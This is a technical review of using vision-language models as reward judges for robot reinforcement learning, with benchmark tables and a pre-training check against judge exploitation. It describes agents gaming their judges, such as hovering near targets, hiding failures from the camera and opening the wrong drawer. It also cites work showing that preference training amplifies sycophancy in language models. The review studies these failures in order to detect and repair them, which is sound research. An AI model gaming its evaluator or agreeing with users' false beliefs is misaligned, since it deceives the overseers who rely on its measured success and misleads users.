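Huang and colleagues separated the two kinds of error by adding mistakes to a judge with access to the game's true state. One version left out some subgoal rewards. The other rewarded every subgoal but also gave a one-off reward of 0.1 at certain wrong places on the map. The false rewards lowered the final score more. The comparison is somewhat uneven because a given percentage of the places on the map is presumably a far larger number than the same percentage of the subgoals.

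They also tested agents in three rooms of *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which the agent must fetch a key before leaving through a door. Some agents received a curiosity bonus, an extra reward for reaching unfamiliar situations. The learning score in the table rises with the total reward an agent collects during training.

| Reward in addition to the game's own | Reached the exit | Learning score |
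|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | – |
| Curiosity bonus | 100% | 0.55 |
| Correct subgoal rewards | 100% | 0.29 |
| Curiosity bonus and correct subgoal rewards | 100% | 0.61 |
| Curiosity bonus and subgoal rewards that also pay for coming close | 73% | 0.18 |
| Curiosity bonus and subgoal rewards in any order | 17% | 0.05 |

An agent rewarded for getting close to its target could earn reward by falling off a cliff near the target. When the agent could earn rewards in any order, it kept heading for the door, the target of the last instruction, without the key.

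Huang and colleagues treat the agent with only a curiosity bonus as the case in which a judge misses every completed subgoal. That agent did much better than the agents with false rewards, which supports their claim, but its success depended on the bonus. Without it, an agent whose judge misses everything has only the game's own reward, and the agent trained on that reward alone never reached the exit. False negatives therefore do little harm only if something else keeps the agent exploring.

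The team also trained agents with real judges, built by fine-tuning CLIP, a 2021 image-text model, on recordings from each game. In Crafter, a two-dimensional survival game, one judge had a precision of 0.98 on test recordings, yet the agent that used it scored 10.8, compared with 16.8 for an agent with no judge. Huang and colleagues attribute the lower score to false positives in situations unlike the recordings. But they also found that the fixed list of instructions hindered the agent, for instance by leaving out zombie attacks, so the judge can't account for the whole gap. Their gridworld, in which the agent must visit objects in a set order, gives clearer evidence. Precision there was about 0.7, and agents with two different judges scored 12.4 and 19.4, compared with 24.9 without one.

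### Perceived and true success

A judge that reasons about a video might be harder to exploit than CLIP, which can only compare an image with a description. *SOLE-R1* (Schroeder, Weng and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 40 robot tasks in four simulators and on a real arm. Each agent began with random actions, had no demonstrations, and received only the judge's estimate of progress towards the goal as its reward.

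Perceived success is the highest progress that the judge reported for the final policy, and true success is the highest true reward that the policy reached. If perceived success is high and true success is low, the agent has exploited the judge. If both are low, the judge correctly gave the policy low scores, but those scores didn't teach the agent the task.

Agents succeeded at least half the time on 7 of the 40 tasks with GPT-5 as the judge, and on 5 with Gemini 3 Pro. Most of the failures came from agents exploiting the judge. With SOLE-R1, an 8-billion-parameter model that Schroeder and colleagues trained for this purpose, agents reached the same success rate on 24 tasks, and the failures came mostly from weak or noisy scores. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro date from 2025, and newer models may be harder to exploit.

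The researchers then went through 100 attempts by hand and gave each failure one main cause. Three kinds of error recurred with every judge:

- The judge missed a brief event, such as a latch releasing.
- The view was incomplete, so the judge could not tell whether the robot had grasped or fully inserted an object.
- The judge gave partial credit because the scene resembled success, for example when the gripper was next to a handle it had not pulled.

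In another category of cases, the judge reported success even though the visible evidence contradicted it. For example, it might classify an object as lifted when it was only hidden from view, or as grasped when the gripper was only near it.

| Main cause of failure | SOLE-R1 | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Pro | Gemini Robotics-ER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed brief event | 34% | 14% | 17% | 19% |
| Unclear state in an incomplete view | 29% | 11% | 13% | 15% |
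| Credit for resembling success | 15% | 18% | 20% | 21% |
| Success reported against the evidence | 9% | 42% | 38% | 35% |
| Other | 13% | 15% | 12% | 10% |

The categories depend on the reviewers' judgement, but the difference in the fourth row is large. SOLE-R1 usually gives a low score when what happened isn't visible. That makes it harder to exploit, but the agent then gets no credit for near misses it could have learned from. False negatives hindered learning in these tasks, which qualifies the argument of Huang and colleagues.

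Part of the difference comes from the training data. SOLE-R1 was trained on successful demonstrations and on altered versions that simulate failure, in which the robot makes random movements or undoes its progress. When Schroeder and colleagues removed the simulated failures and kept only successful recordings, some with sections played backwards, agents exploited the resulting judge much more often, learning to hover near the target or hide the failure from the camera. Removing general training on spatial relations also increased exploitation. Removing the written reasoning mainly made the scores flatter, so agents learned less from them.

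The reward scheme probably made exploitation worse. At every step, the agent's reward was its current progress score rather than the increase since the previous step, so it could keep collecting reward by holding a pose that the judge wrongly scored as progress.

### When accuracy on recordings does predict success

The reinforcement-learning results in *RoboReward* are more encouraging. Lee and colleagues trained a real robot arm on two tasks that were new to both the judge and the arm's existing policy. A person or a model scored each attempt once, at the end. The table shows how often the arm truly succeeded in 20 trials after training.

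| Source of the reward | Put the toy monkey on the towel | Open the drawer |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 5% | 10% |
| Person | 75% | 90% |
| RoboReward-8B | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |

RoboReward-8B was also the more accurate of the two models on recordings. Lee and colleagues compared several versions of a judge in simulation and found a correlation of 0.83 between a version's accuracy on held-out recordings and the success of the agent trained with it. Accuracy on recordings can therefore be a useful guide to how well a judge will work in training.

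RoboReward may be a better guide here because the agent had less freedom. The arm started with a policy trained on a large set of demonstrations, and the learning algorithm adjusted only the random noise that this policy takes as input. The arm could therefore choose among movements the policy already produced, but it could hardly arrive at a strange pose. In the tests by Schroeder and colleagues, agents started from random actions, and RoboReward produced almost no success outside one of the simulators. Those tests were also a harder use of RoboReward, which Lee and colleagues had built to score finished attempts.

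Errors still hurt performance. Gemini Robotics-ER scored a shut drawer above an open one, and an agent trained on such scores gets more reward for the wrong outcome. The published success rates don't show how much of the shortfall came from exploitation and how much from correct attempts that went unrewarded.

In the simulations, agents learned almost as well from a trained judge's progress scores as from exact rewards, but much worse from a trained judge's yes-or-no verdicts. This complicates the advice to avoid partial credit, because scores for partial progress can guide an agent before it succeeds, even though they also give it more to exploit.

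### Fooling the drawer automaton

An automaton replaces one question about the whole task with several narrower ones, and the judge can get each of them wrong in a different way. Suppose the judge in the drawer task follows the rule in *RM-VLM* that a cube out of sight is in the drawer, and also mistakes the dark gripper in front of the shut drawer for the gap of an open drawer. An agent could then earn the full reward without opening the drawer.

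| What happens | True label | Judge's label | Stage before → after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cube slides behind the cabinet, still within reach | { } | {in} | $u_0 \to u_0$ | 0 |
| Gripper stops in front of the shut drawer | { } | {open, in} | $u_0 \to u_1$ | 0 |
| Gripper stays there | { } | {open, in} | $u_1 \to u_2$ | 0 |
| Gripper moves away | { } | {in} | $u_2 \to u_A$ | 1 |

Reaching $u_A$ proves only that the judge gave certain answers in a certain order.

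The automaton gives some protection. A judge that saw only the final scene would have rewarded the agent at the first row, where the drawer is shut and the cube is out of sight. Because the automaton requires *open* first, the judge would have to misread a second time for the agent to get that reward. In the *Montezuma's Revenge* test, dropping the required order cut success from 100% to 17%, even though the agent had really reached every subgoal it was rewarded for. Rewarding each transition only once also helps, because the agent can't collect more by holding a pose. If the automaton has transitions back to earlier stages, this holds only if the agent loses the reward when it moves back, as in the automata of Parac and Ardon.

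Intermediate rewards remove part of this protection. Suppose an exploring robot triggers each of the two misreadings by chance in one episode out of 100. If the machine gives a reward only at the end, both misreadings have to occur in the same episode, about once in 10,000 episodes. If it also rewards reaching $u_1$, the agent can learn to produce the false *open* first and then look for the other misreading, which takes a few hundred episodes in total. Huang and colleagues use similar reasoning to explain why subgoal rewards speed up learning of the real task, and it also applies to a false route. They model the search as a random walk, in which the expected time grows with the square of the distance, so dividing the route into three equal parts cuts the time to a third.

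The policy also receives the current stage as input, so it can learn a different way to fool the judge at each stage. Tracking a probability distribution over stages makes a single false yes less useful to the agent, but a few identical ones in a row can still move most of the probability to the next stage, as with the shadow on the drawer. A shadow might move away by chance, but training can reward the agent for holding a pose that keeps fooling the judge.

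A prerequisite subgoal is hard to fake if the judge detects it reliably, as with the drawer's lock in the *RM-VLM* robot scene. If the automaton requires *unlocked* before *open*, the agent will probably have to press the real button, but it can still fake opening the drawer afterwards.

Missed completions can also push an agent towards exploiting the judge. If the judge rarely recognizes a cube that is in the drawer but always accepts one held in front of the drawer, the agent earns reward reliably only by holding the cube in front. If the judge accepts neither, the agent never reaches the later stages and can't learn them.

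### Deliberate attacks

Lorenzo Nodari's *Adversarial Attacks to Reward Machine-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) is about a different danger, that someone deliberately interferes with an agent that relies on a reward machine. Parac and Ardon cite it for the point that a wrong label can cause a wrong transition and lead to a worse policy.

An attacker wants the agent to fail and can choose when to interfere. In the gridworld with signs in the first room, for example, an attacker who understood the automaton could change only the label that contains the signs, and the agent would go after the wrong symbol. During training, nobody wants the task to fail, but the agent's own behaviour produces images that mislead the judge, and the reward reinforces that behaviour.

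The two problems therefore need different defences. Securing the camera feed and the connection to the judge makes an attack harder, but it does not stop a robot from holding its gripper in front of the drawer. Detecting that behaviour requires comparing the judge's verdicts with what really happened during training.

### Making the judge stricter

The remedy that Huang and colleagues propose is a reward called BiMI, short for binary mutual information. A score counts as a yes only if it reaches a threshold $\hat q$. They set the threshold so that 90% of correct pairs of behaviour and instruction pass. The agent receives the reward once, and the pointer then moves to the next instruction. BiMI also lowers the reward if the judge says yes too often:

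$$r = \max\big(\mathbb{1}[\text{score} \ge \hat q] - p(l),\, 0\big)$$

Here $p(l)$ is the share of steps at which the judge marked instruction $l$ as fulfilled under the previous version of the policy. If that share was 40%, the reward for the next positive judgment is 0.6. If the agent finds a pose that the judge marks as fulfilling the instruction at 95% of steps, the reward drops to 0.05.

On the gridworld, the stricter threshold and one-time reward raised the score of agents trained with one judge from 12.4 to 31.2, and subtracting $p(l)$ raised it further to 37.5. In Crafter, the subtraction lowered the score from 10.7 to 7.95, because the agent has to repeat some actions to survive, such as drinking water. The drawer task could have the same problem. An open drawer stays open, so the judge's answer would correctly be yes for much of a successful episode, and BiMI would reduce the reward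 for opening it.

A curiosity bonus alone scored 55.5 on the gridworld, and adding BiMI with the same judge raised the score only to 57.7. The combination helped much more in *Montezuma's Revenge*, raising the score from 0.174 to 0.267. Huang and colleagues choose the threshold using only correct pairs, so it limits missed successes but not false alarms.

Gumbsch and colleagues leave the judge unchanged and improve the instruction in its prompt. Their method, Demo2Reward, needs three to ten demonstrations of the task. A program cuts each demonstration off at every time step, so a recording of 50 frames gives 50 clips, and a person marks whether the task is complete at each point. A second vision-language model receives the current instruction with examples of the judge's mistakes, and suggests a new wording. The program keeps the new wording if it improves

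$$\text{TNR} + 0.01 \cdot \text{TPR}$$

where TNR is the share of unfinished clips that the judge rejects and TPR is its true positive rate. The small weight makes avoiding a false yes the priority. It is an extreme choice. A judge that always says no scores exactly 1, while one that rejects 99% of the unfinished clips and accepts 90% of the finished ones scores only 0.999. To beat the useless judge, a wording needs a false positive rate below one hundredth of its true positive rate. Gumbsch and colleagues found that the search rarely recovers once it has reached a prompt that always gives no. They therefore run it several times with different starting points and models, and keep the best result.

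One search takes 1.5 to 4 hours and adds no overhead during training. Agents trained with the improved instructions outperformed those trained with other vision-language rewards on a range of simulated tasks. On a real robot, they did about as well as agents trained on true rewards.

All the negative examples, however, come from the early parts of successful demonstrations. They teach the judge not to mistake a nut in the gripper for an assembled nut, which was the error in the original example, but they don't include cases where a cube is behind the cabinet or the gripper blocks the view. In experiments by Schroeder and colleagues, a judge trained without genuine failures was easier to exploit, which suggests that this gap matters.

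### Offline tests and online tests

*RM-VLM* gets good results with a weak judge because it trains agents offline, which keeps them close to recorded behaviour. On the robot scene, Parac and Ardon's agents could not collect new images to find more of the judge's errors. If no recording shows the gripper held in front of the shut drawer, the agent never receives a reward for holding it there.

Their online agents could explore freely only on GeoGrid, where the small classifier that supplied the labels had an accuracy that rounded to 100.0% and a precision of at least 99.8% for every proposition. Because the agents had so few errors to find, the experiment tested learning speed more than resistance to exploitation.

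Huang and colleagues ran something close to the missing test. Their pointer is a simple automaton with its stages in a row, and an imperfect visual judge's scores determine when it advances while the agent learns online. Under the original rule, the agent received the judge's score as reward at every step, and the pointer advanced once the total reached 2. Many small scores for near misses could therefore advance it. The gridworld agents trained under this rule did worse than agents with no judge. The improvement to 31.2 came from changing the rule while keeping the same judge. The new rule changed both the threshold and the reward, so the result doesn't show which mattered more, but it does show that the design of the rule can matter as much as the judge.

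Agents in Prob-IRM, which also learned online, did better with simulated sensors than with trained classifiers. The sensors failed at random, so an agent could not learn to cause the failures. Classifiers and vision-language models make repeatable errors, which an agent could learn to cause. Gemma's frequent false positives on the shut drawer would give an online agent many misread images to find.

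## Testing and repairing a judge before training on it

Two routine checks on a judge are whether it separates successes from failures on recordings and whether the agent's true success rate rises during training. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CRITICHACK*, report training runs in which the judge passed both checks but the robot also became more likely to open the wrong drawer. They developed a test that predicts this problem from attempts recorded before training.

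### The middle drawer and the upper drawer

Their main judge was Robometer, which Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (*Robometer*, 2026) built from a 4-billion-parameter vision-language model. For each frame of a video, it estimates the robot's progress on an instruction and the probability of success. Liang and colleagues trained it on more than a million recordings. Some training examples paired a video with the instruction for a different task and set the correct progress score to zero. Given one instruction and two videos of different tasks in unfamiliar scenes, Robometer picked the matching video 97.6% of the time. While a real robot arm was training to move a bowl from a dish rack onto a cluttered table, RoboReward-4B, a smaller version of the *RoboReward* judge, wrongly reported success 45 times, and Robometer zero times. RoboReward-4B often made this error after the arm had handled some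 other object.

Luo and colleagues told a simulated robot to "open the middle drawer" of a cabinet whose upper drawer was already partly open. An attempt counted as a success if the middle drawer ended at least 54 mm open. A failed attempt counted as a wrong-object failure if the upper drawer opened more than 20 mm further. They determined these outcomes from the simulator's record of the drawer positions, while the judge saw only images.

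The robot's starting policy, learned from demonstrations, succeeded in 17.2% of attempts and opened the wrong drawer in 14.1%. Each training run consisted of 5,040 further attempts. The table shows the average change in percentage points, measured on 512 test episodes per policy.

| Reward during training | Runs | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robometer's success probability | 5 | +10.2 | +10.9 |
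| RoboReward-8B's score | 3 | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Robometer's published training recipe | 3 | +5.7 | +11.1 |
| True completion, from the simulator | 5 | +13.9 | +1.6 |

Wrong-object failures rose in every run with a learned judge. They also rose slightly under the true reward, but that rise is within the margin of error. In the SOLE-R1 tests, exploitation appeared as high judge scores with low true success, but here true success rose as well.

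The published recipe rewards progress and ends an episode once Robometer's success probability exceeds 0.6. In a separate set of drawer attempts, 73% of successes and 89% of wrong-object failures scored above that threshold.

A second study used another drawer layout and a policy that had already trained against learned judges. Success rose by 8.4 points and wrong-object failures rose by 3.8. Luo and colleagues compared each test episode before and after training, over five runs. Other kinds of failure became successes in 302 cases and wrong-object failures in 189, while only 45 successes became wrong-object failures. So the robot mostly went from opening no drawer to opening one, sometimes the wrong one.

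The policies behaved similarly on a real Franka arm, without further training. Over 120 trials each, the starting policy opened the wrong drawer in 8.3% of trials, the policies trained on Robometer in 24.2%, and those trained on true completion in 10.0%. They succeeded in 10.8%, 17.5% and 20.0% of trials, respectively. The difference between the two rewards in how often the policies opened the wrong drawer is larger than chance would explain, but the difference in success is not.

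### How a good average hides the problem

On the starting policy's attempts, Robometer's AUROC for successes against all failures was 0.850, which looks good. For successes against wrong-object failures alone it was 0.539, close to guessing. Let $S$ be the successes, $W$ the wrong-object failures and $N$ the other failures. AUROC is an average over pairs of one success and one failure, so it splits exactly into two parts:

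$$A_{S,\,W \cup N} = \lambda A_{S,W} + (1-\lambda) A_{S,N}, \qquad \lambda = \frac{|W|}{|W|+|N|}$$

Of the 424 failures, 72 were wrong-object failures, so their share $\lambda$ is 0.17. Robometer's AUROC was 0.539 for successes against wrong-object failures and 0.914 for successes against the other failures, which gives an overall AUROC of $0.17 \times 0.539 + 0.83 \times 0.914 = 0.850$. Even if Robometer had scored every wrong-object failure above every success, its overall AUROC would still have been 0.76. In the second drawer study, it did tend to score wrong-object failures above successes, with an AUROC of 0.372 for that comparison and 0.813 overall.

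Average error on recordings can hide a problem in the same way. Lee and colleagues found that more accurate judges produced more successful agents, but that finding doesn't show what the agents did when they failed.

### Which outcomes training makes more common

The second check passes because training can increase several outcomes at once. A standard idealization of reinforcement learning shows which ones. Suppose training looks for the policy $\pi$ that maximizes average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting policy $\pi_0$:

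$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \beta \, \text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

The KL divergence is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_0)$ over the new policy's attempts, and a large $\beta$ keeps the new policy close to the old one. At the maximum, the derivative for each possible attempt $\tau$ must be zero, with a constant $\mu$ that keeps the probabilities summing to 1:

$$r(\tau) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(\tau)}{\pi_0(\tau)} - \beta - \mu = 0$$

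Solving for $\pi(\tau)$ shows that it is proportional to $\pi_0(\tau)\,e^{r(\tau)/\beta}$. Adding up all attempts with the same outcome $c$ gives

$$p_\beta(c) = \frac{p_0(c)\,M_c}{\sum_k p_0(k)\,M_k}, \qquad M_c = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\big[e^{r/\beta} \mid c\big]$$

The new frequency of an outcome is its old frequency times its average exponentiated reward, rescaled so that the frequencies sum to 1. If $\beta$ is large, $e^{r/\beta}$ is about $1 + r/\beta$, and the formula becomes

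$$p_\beta(c) \approx p_0(c)\left(1 + \frac{\bar r_c - \bar r}{\beta}\right)$$

where $\bar r_c$ is the outcome's mean reward and $\bar r$ the mean over all attempts. Under weak optimization, an outcome therefore grows if its mean reward is above the overall mean. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derived the same condition for language models trained on human preferences. In their case the growing outcome is agreement with a user's false belief, which becomes more common if agreeing answers earn more on average than correcting ones.

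On the drawer task, Robometer gave successes a mean score of 0.64 and wrong-object failures 0.61, and its mean over all attempts was 0.32. The other failures must then average about 0.18. If every attempt with the same outcome had the same score, the formula would give these percentages:

| Optimization strength, $1/\beta$ | Success | Wrong-object | Other failures | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
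| 0 (starting policy) | 17.2 | 14.1 | 68.7 | 0.32 |
| 1 | 23.2 | 18.4 | 58.4 | 0.37 |
| 2 | 29.7 | 22.9 | 47.3 | 0.42 |
| 9 | 59.2 | 37.0 | 3.8 | 0.61 |
| 50 | 84.5 | 15.5 | 0.0 | 0.64 |

Successes and wrong-object failures both become more common as low-scoring failures become rarer. Successes score slightly higher, but wrong-object failures become less common only once the policy's mean score passes 0.61. At a strength of 50, wrong-object failures are still more common than before training.

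In practice, scores vary within each outcome, and under strong optimization the highest scores matter most. Of the 16 attempts that Robometer scored highest in the second drawer study, 13 were wrong-object failures. Luo and colleagues also tried a restricted form of training that only chose among 24 fixed noise sequences for the policy. One run cut successes from 12 to 4 out of 64 and raised wrong-object failures from 8 to 54. A designer would notice that drop in success, but the milder case is harder to catch.

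The formula only approximates the main training runs, because they limited the size of each update and did not maximize this exact objective. When Luo and colleagues applied it to the individual scores, it predicted that success would rise by 9.7 points and wrong-object failures by 7.2. The measured rises, averaged over eight runs, were 10.0 and 10.2. Training can also produce movements that the starting policy never made, which cannot be predicted by reweighting that policy's attempts.

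In the restricted form of training, predicted and measured changes in wrong-object failures had a rank correlation of 0.89 across 26 settings. But the researchers chose $\beta$ for each setting to match the reward gain that training had reached, so the predicted sizes were not true forecasts. Subtracting the overall mean reward from an outcome's mean reward requires no such fitting, and across the drawer runs with Robometer, this difference for wrong-object failures had a correlation of 0.80 with the measured change. The AUROC between successes and wrong-object failures had a correlation of only 0.10 with that change, so it is a poor warning sign even though it reveals the judge's flaw.

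### Predictions made before training

A stacking task provided a stricter test. The robot had to place a bright red cube on a wooden block, with a second cube nearby as a decoy. The starting policy mostly chose a cube by its position, so swapping the cubes usually didn't change where the robot reached. More decoy stacks therefore meant fewer target stacks, and the relevant comparison was between decoy stacks and target stacks, not between decoy stacks and all attempts.

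Robometer scored stacks from the second position higher than stacks from the first. When the target was in the first position and a nearly red decoy was in the second, decoy stacks scored 0.67 on average and target stacks 0.55. Luo and colleagues predicted that training on Robometer's scores would increase decoy stacks, and they rose from 20% to 69%. Training on true success instead eliminated decoy stacks.

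For two other arrangements, they predicted no increase. When they swapped the cubes, Robometer's scores averaged 0.73 for target stacks and 0.52 for decoy stacks. When they left the target in the first position and trained with both a nearly red and a blue decoy, Robometer scored stacks of the blue cube very low. The policy chose the same position whichever decoy was present, so the low scores for blue also steered it away from the nearly red cube. In both arrangements, decoy stacks fell from 18% to zero, and success rose to 88% and 84%. Whether training on this judge caused harm therefore depended on where the cubes stood and what else was in the training mix.

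### The four-step check

The rule needs only the starting policy's attempts, so a designer can apply it before training:

1. Run the starting policy once on the evaluation episodes.
2. Label each attempt as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure, without using the judge.
3. Score every attempt with the reward that training would use.
4. Flag the reward if wrong-object failures score higher on average than the attempts they compete with.

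This took 120 to 512 attempts in the published studies, about a tenth or less of one training run. Without simulator state to supply the labels, a person can label the attempts by watching the videos. The table lists all nine studies. Its last column shows the change in wrong-object failures under the learned reward minus the change under the true reward, in percentage points.

| Task | Reward | Mean for wrong-object failures | Mean for competing attempts | Flagged? | Difference from true reward |
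|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer | Robometer | 0.61 | 0.32 | yes | +9.2 |
| Drawer | RoboReward-8B | 0.95 | 0.79 | yes | +9.7 |
| Drawer | Robometer's recipe | 0.70 | 0.63 | yes | +9.2 |
| Drawer, second layout | Robometer | 0.70 | 0.34 | yes | +5.3 |
| Drawer | Re-rendered Robometer | 0.19 | 0.27 | no | 0.0 |
| Stacking, target first | Robometer | 0.67 | 0.55 | yes | +68.8 |
| Stacking, target second | Robometer | 0.52 | 0.73 | no | 0.0 |
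| Stacking, two decoys | Robometer | about 0.45 | 0.67 | no | 0.0 |
| Stacking, target first | Re-rendered Robometer | 0.01 | 0.55 | no | 0.0 |

The check's predictions were correct in all nine studies. Luo and colleagues made seven of them before training, all except those for the two drawer studies that used Robometer's plain success probability. They also scored the real arm's videos. On the starting policy's trials, Robometer's average score was 0.59 for wrong-object failures, 0.34 for successes, and 0.10 for all trials together, so the check would have flagged Robometer on real images too.

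Nine out of nine is a strong record, but the studies come from one team and two tasks, and several share a starting policy. The fourth step also takes judgement about which attempts to compare. If the designer had compared decoy stacks with all attempts, as on the drawer task, the check would have wrongly flagged both harmless stacking arrangements, where the overall means were only 0.34 and 0.30. On the drawer task, comparing wrong-object failures with successes would have missed a harmful case, because the failures scored 0.61 and the successes 0.64. Luo and colleagues knew which comparison to use for stacking because they had swapped the cubes and seen that the robot kept reaching for the same place. A designer with a new task would need similar evidence.

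The check also covers only failures that the designer has thought to label and that the starting policy already produces. If the robot learns a new way to fool the judge during training, the original attempts will not include it. Repeating the check on later versions of the policy would catch some of these cases but would require more labels.

### Putting the other objects back

If the check flags a reward, training more gently doesn't solve the problem. Wrong-object failures grew at every checkpoint as the policy moved away from its starting point. Luo and colleagues therefore changed the images the judge receives. After each attempt, a program restores the simulator's saved states, moves every object that the instruction doesn't name back to its initial position, and renders the frames again. Robometer then scores these frames with the usual instruction. If the instruction names a different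 drawer and the robot opens only the upper one, the new frames show the upper drawer where it started, and the robot gets little credit.

Training on this re-rendered reward raised success on the drawer task by 14.1 points and wrong-object failures by 1.9 points, about the same as training on true completion. In the stacking arrangement where decoy stacks had reached 69%, they fell to zero, and success rose from 19% to 82%. On the real arm, the resulting policies opened the wrong drawer in 10.8% of trials and succeeded in 18.3%.

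Rendering the frames again without moving anything back did not help, so the improvement must come from the reset. A simpler rule, which gave no reward if any unnamed object had moved by more than 1 mm, failed on the drawer task. In 85 of the starting policy's 88 successes, the robot had nudged another drawer by more than 1 mm, and training with the rule cut successes to 25 out of 512.

The repair requires a simulator that can restore the state behind each frame, and someone has to specify which simulated object "the middle drawer" refers to. It can't be used when the robot trains in the real world, because no program can put the upper drawer back in a photograph without changing anything else. One could try an image-editing model, but its mistakes would enter the reward. The real-arm result is consistent with this limitation because those policies had trained entirely in simulation.

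A simulator that stores object positions can often also compute whether a subgoal is complete. For opening a drawer, this takes a single comparison with a threshold. The re-rendered reward is therefore most useful where the objects are easy to list but success is hard to define in code. It also does not correct errors about the named object. If the robot holds the right cube in front of the drawer and the judge classifies it as inside, the cube stays in the same place in the new frames, so the judge can repeat the error.

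Another repair is to train a small classifier on labelled outcomes and use it as the reward. On the second drawer layout, this raised success by 15.8 points without increasing wrong-object failures. The classifier needed 384 labelled attempts, including some by policies that had trained against a learned judge. It works only for the task it was trained on, but it is the more practical of the two repairs for real-world training.

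### Running the check at every transition

Luo and colleagues tested rewards for whole tasks. No published experiment has applied their check to a task automaton, so using it there is an inference from their results. The reasoning carries over fairly directly, because the policy receives the current stage as input and can change its behaviour at each stage separately, so attempts at a stage compete mainly with other attempts at the same stage.

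Suppose the drawer automaton is in $u_1$, waiting for the cube, and the designer collects 200 attempts from there. Each transition pays 1.

| What the robot does | Attempts | Judge says yes | Mean reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puts the cube in the drawer | 20 | 18 | 0.90 |
| Holds the cube in front of the opening | 30 | 18 | 0.60 |
| Drops it elsewhere or gets stuck | 150 | 3 | 0.02 |
| All attempts | 200 | 39 | 0.20 |

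The judge gives a false yes in 21 of 180 failures (12%) overall, but the rate is three times as high for failures where the cube is held in front, so the check flags this transition. Parac, Ardon and colleagues already need labelled recordings to estimate one false positive rate per proposition, and a designer could use the same labels to split that rate by type of failure.

The score should be the reward the agent would actually receive. If the automaton tracks a belief over stages, this is the change in expected reward rather than the judge's raw verdict. If the automaton gives reward only at the end, the designer should score a false transition by adding up the reward the agent receives from that point to the end of the episode. Each attempt also needs an outcome label from a source other than the judge, such as simulator state, a sensor on the drawer or a person watching the video.

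Later stages are harder to test because an untrained robot seldom reaches them. If 5% of episodes reach $u_2$, the designer needs 4,000 episodes to see 200 attempts at shutting the drawer. Starting some episodes with the drawer open and the cube inside would be quicker. The sample should also include cases where the automaton is in $u_2$ by mistake and the drawer is empty, since a judge may well behave differently there. Testing three transitions with 120 to 512 attempts each would take roughly 360 to 1,500 attempts in total, fewer than in one of Luo and colleagues' training runs.

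Liang and colleagues report a case where a check like this would probably have helped. A real robot arm had to place a toy corn cob in a pot and then put the lid on, and the judge's verdict moved the task from the first stage to the second. The penalty per step was 2 points in the first stage and 1 in the second, before the judge's progress score was added, so the robot gained by advancing whether or not the corn was in the pot. The starting policy tended to drop the corn beside the pot, and RoboReward often gave those attempts the top score. After training with RoboReward, the robot dropped the corn in various parts of the dish rack, and its success rate was still 20%. With Robometer, which rarely accepted such attempts, success rose to 70%. Scoring the starting policy's first-stage failures with both judges would have shown this difference before training.

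### Naming each object in its own proposition

An automaton could use a separate proposition for each drawer, such as "the middle drawer is open" and "the upper drawer is open". If the robot opened the upper drawer instead of the middle one, only the second proposition would become true and the automaton would stay in its current state, provided that the judge can match each proposition to the right drawer.

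Robometer can't. Luo and colleagues rescored 3,584 attempts after changing only the instruction.

| Instruction | Mean score when the middle drawer was opened | Mean score for wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| "open the middle drawer" | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| "open the top drawer" | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| "pick up the cup" | 0.01 | 0.02 |

Robometer correctly identifies the task as opening a drawer, but when the instruction names the top drawer, it scores attempts that opened the middle one higher. RoboReward-8B does the same, by a small margin (4.91 against 4.83 out of 5). With either judge, both propositions would tend to be judged true whichever drawer had moved. Adding *and not upper* to the arrow's condition would make matters worse by also blocking many real successes. Luo and colleagues tried something similar by subtracting the score for the top drawer from the score for the middle one, and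 the difference ranked wrong-object failures above successes.

They suggest training judges on examples of the same action applied to a different object in the scene. Robometer's mismatched training examples came from other tasks, so few can have shown a robot opening the neighbouring drawer. But Lee and colleagues trained RoboReward on videos paired with nearly correct instructions, so examples of this general kind may not be enough.

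A general-purpose model might do better with separate propositions. Gemma labelled colours and shapes almost perfectly on GeoGrid. Navasardyan and colleagues found in an informal review of errors that detectors mostly flagged it when a robot had handled the wrong object. Robometer itself could distinguish a blue cube from a red one. The hard cases are objects that differ only in position or slightly in colour. Nobody has published a test of general-purpose models on the drawer attempts of Luo and colleagues. A question about the drawer's present state may also be easier than one about the whole attempt, since the middle drawer is shut in most wrong-object failures. Even that is uncertain, because Gemma called a third of the shut drawers open in a scene with only one drawer.

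The wording also matters. The upper drawer was partly open from the start, so "the upper drawer is open" is true before the robot moves and can't show that the robot has pulled it further. The proposition would have to be "the upper drawer has moved", which requires comparing two images. Coloured tape on the drawer fronts would let the question refer to a colour instead of a position. A designer can test the wording on existing recordings by swapping the names of the two drawers. If the judge's preference doesn't switch to the other drawer, the extra proposition gives no protection.

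## What the automaton adds when the judge is a general model

A general-purpose model could judge the drawer task without an automaton if it were given the whole video and asked whether the robot opened the drawer, put the cube in and then closed the drawer. This would remove the propositions, the arrows and the tracking errors, so the automaton is worth keeping only if it adds something the single question doesn't. It might add a memory of finished steps, simpler questions, an enforced order, a reward at each step, or a readable record of the task's progress. The evidence is much better for some of these than for others.

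### The same model with and without stages

Parac and Ardon made the closest comparison. They trained agents offline on the same recordings and used Gemma-4-31B wherever a judge was needed, but in two conditions Gemma judged the whole task. In the GVL condition, the reward was Gemma's completion percentages for the full instruction. In the success-detection condition, Gemma received the frames in their true order and identified the first one at which the whole task was complete. A third group imitated the recordings and used no reward.

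| Task | Imitation | GVL | Success detection | Automaton |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GeoGrid Sequence: red, green, then blue triangle | 0.22 | 0.31 | 0.14 | 1.00 |
| GeoGrid Logic: all six objects in colour order | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.98 |
| Open drawer and window | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.98 |
| Cube in drawer | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.87 |
| MiniWorld Safety: three balls in order, no boxes | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.56 |
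| MiniWorld Alternation: ball, box, ball | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.44 | 0.93 |

The automaton method did best on all 12 tasks, and it still did best on the four robot tasks when Parac and Ardon changed the learning algorithm to Flow Q-Learning. On GeoGrid Sequence, success detection did worse than imitation learning, which doesn't use the reward.

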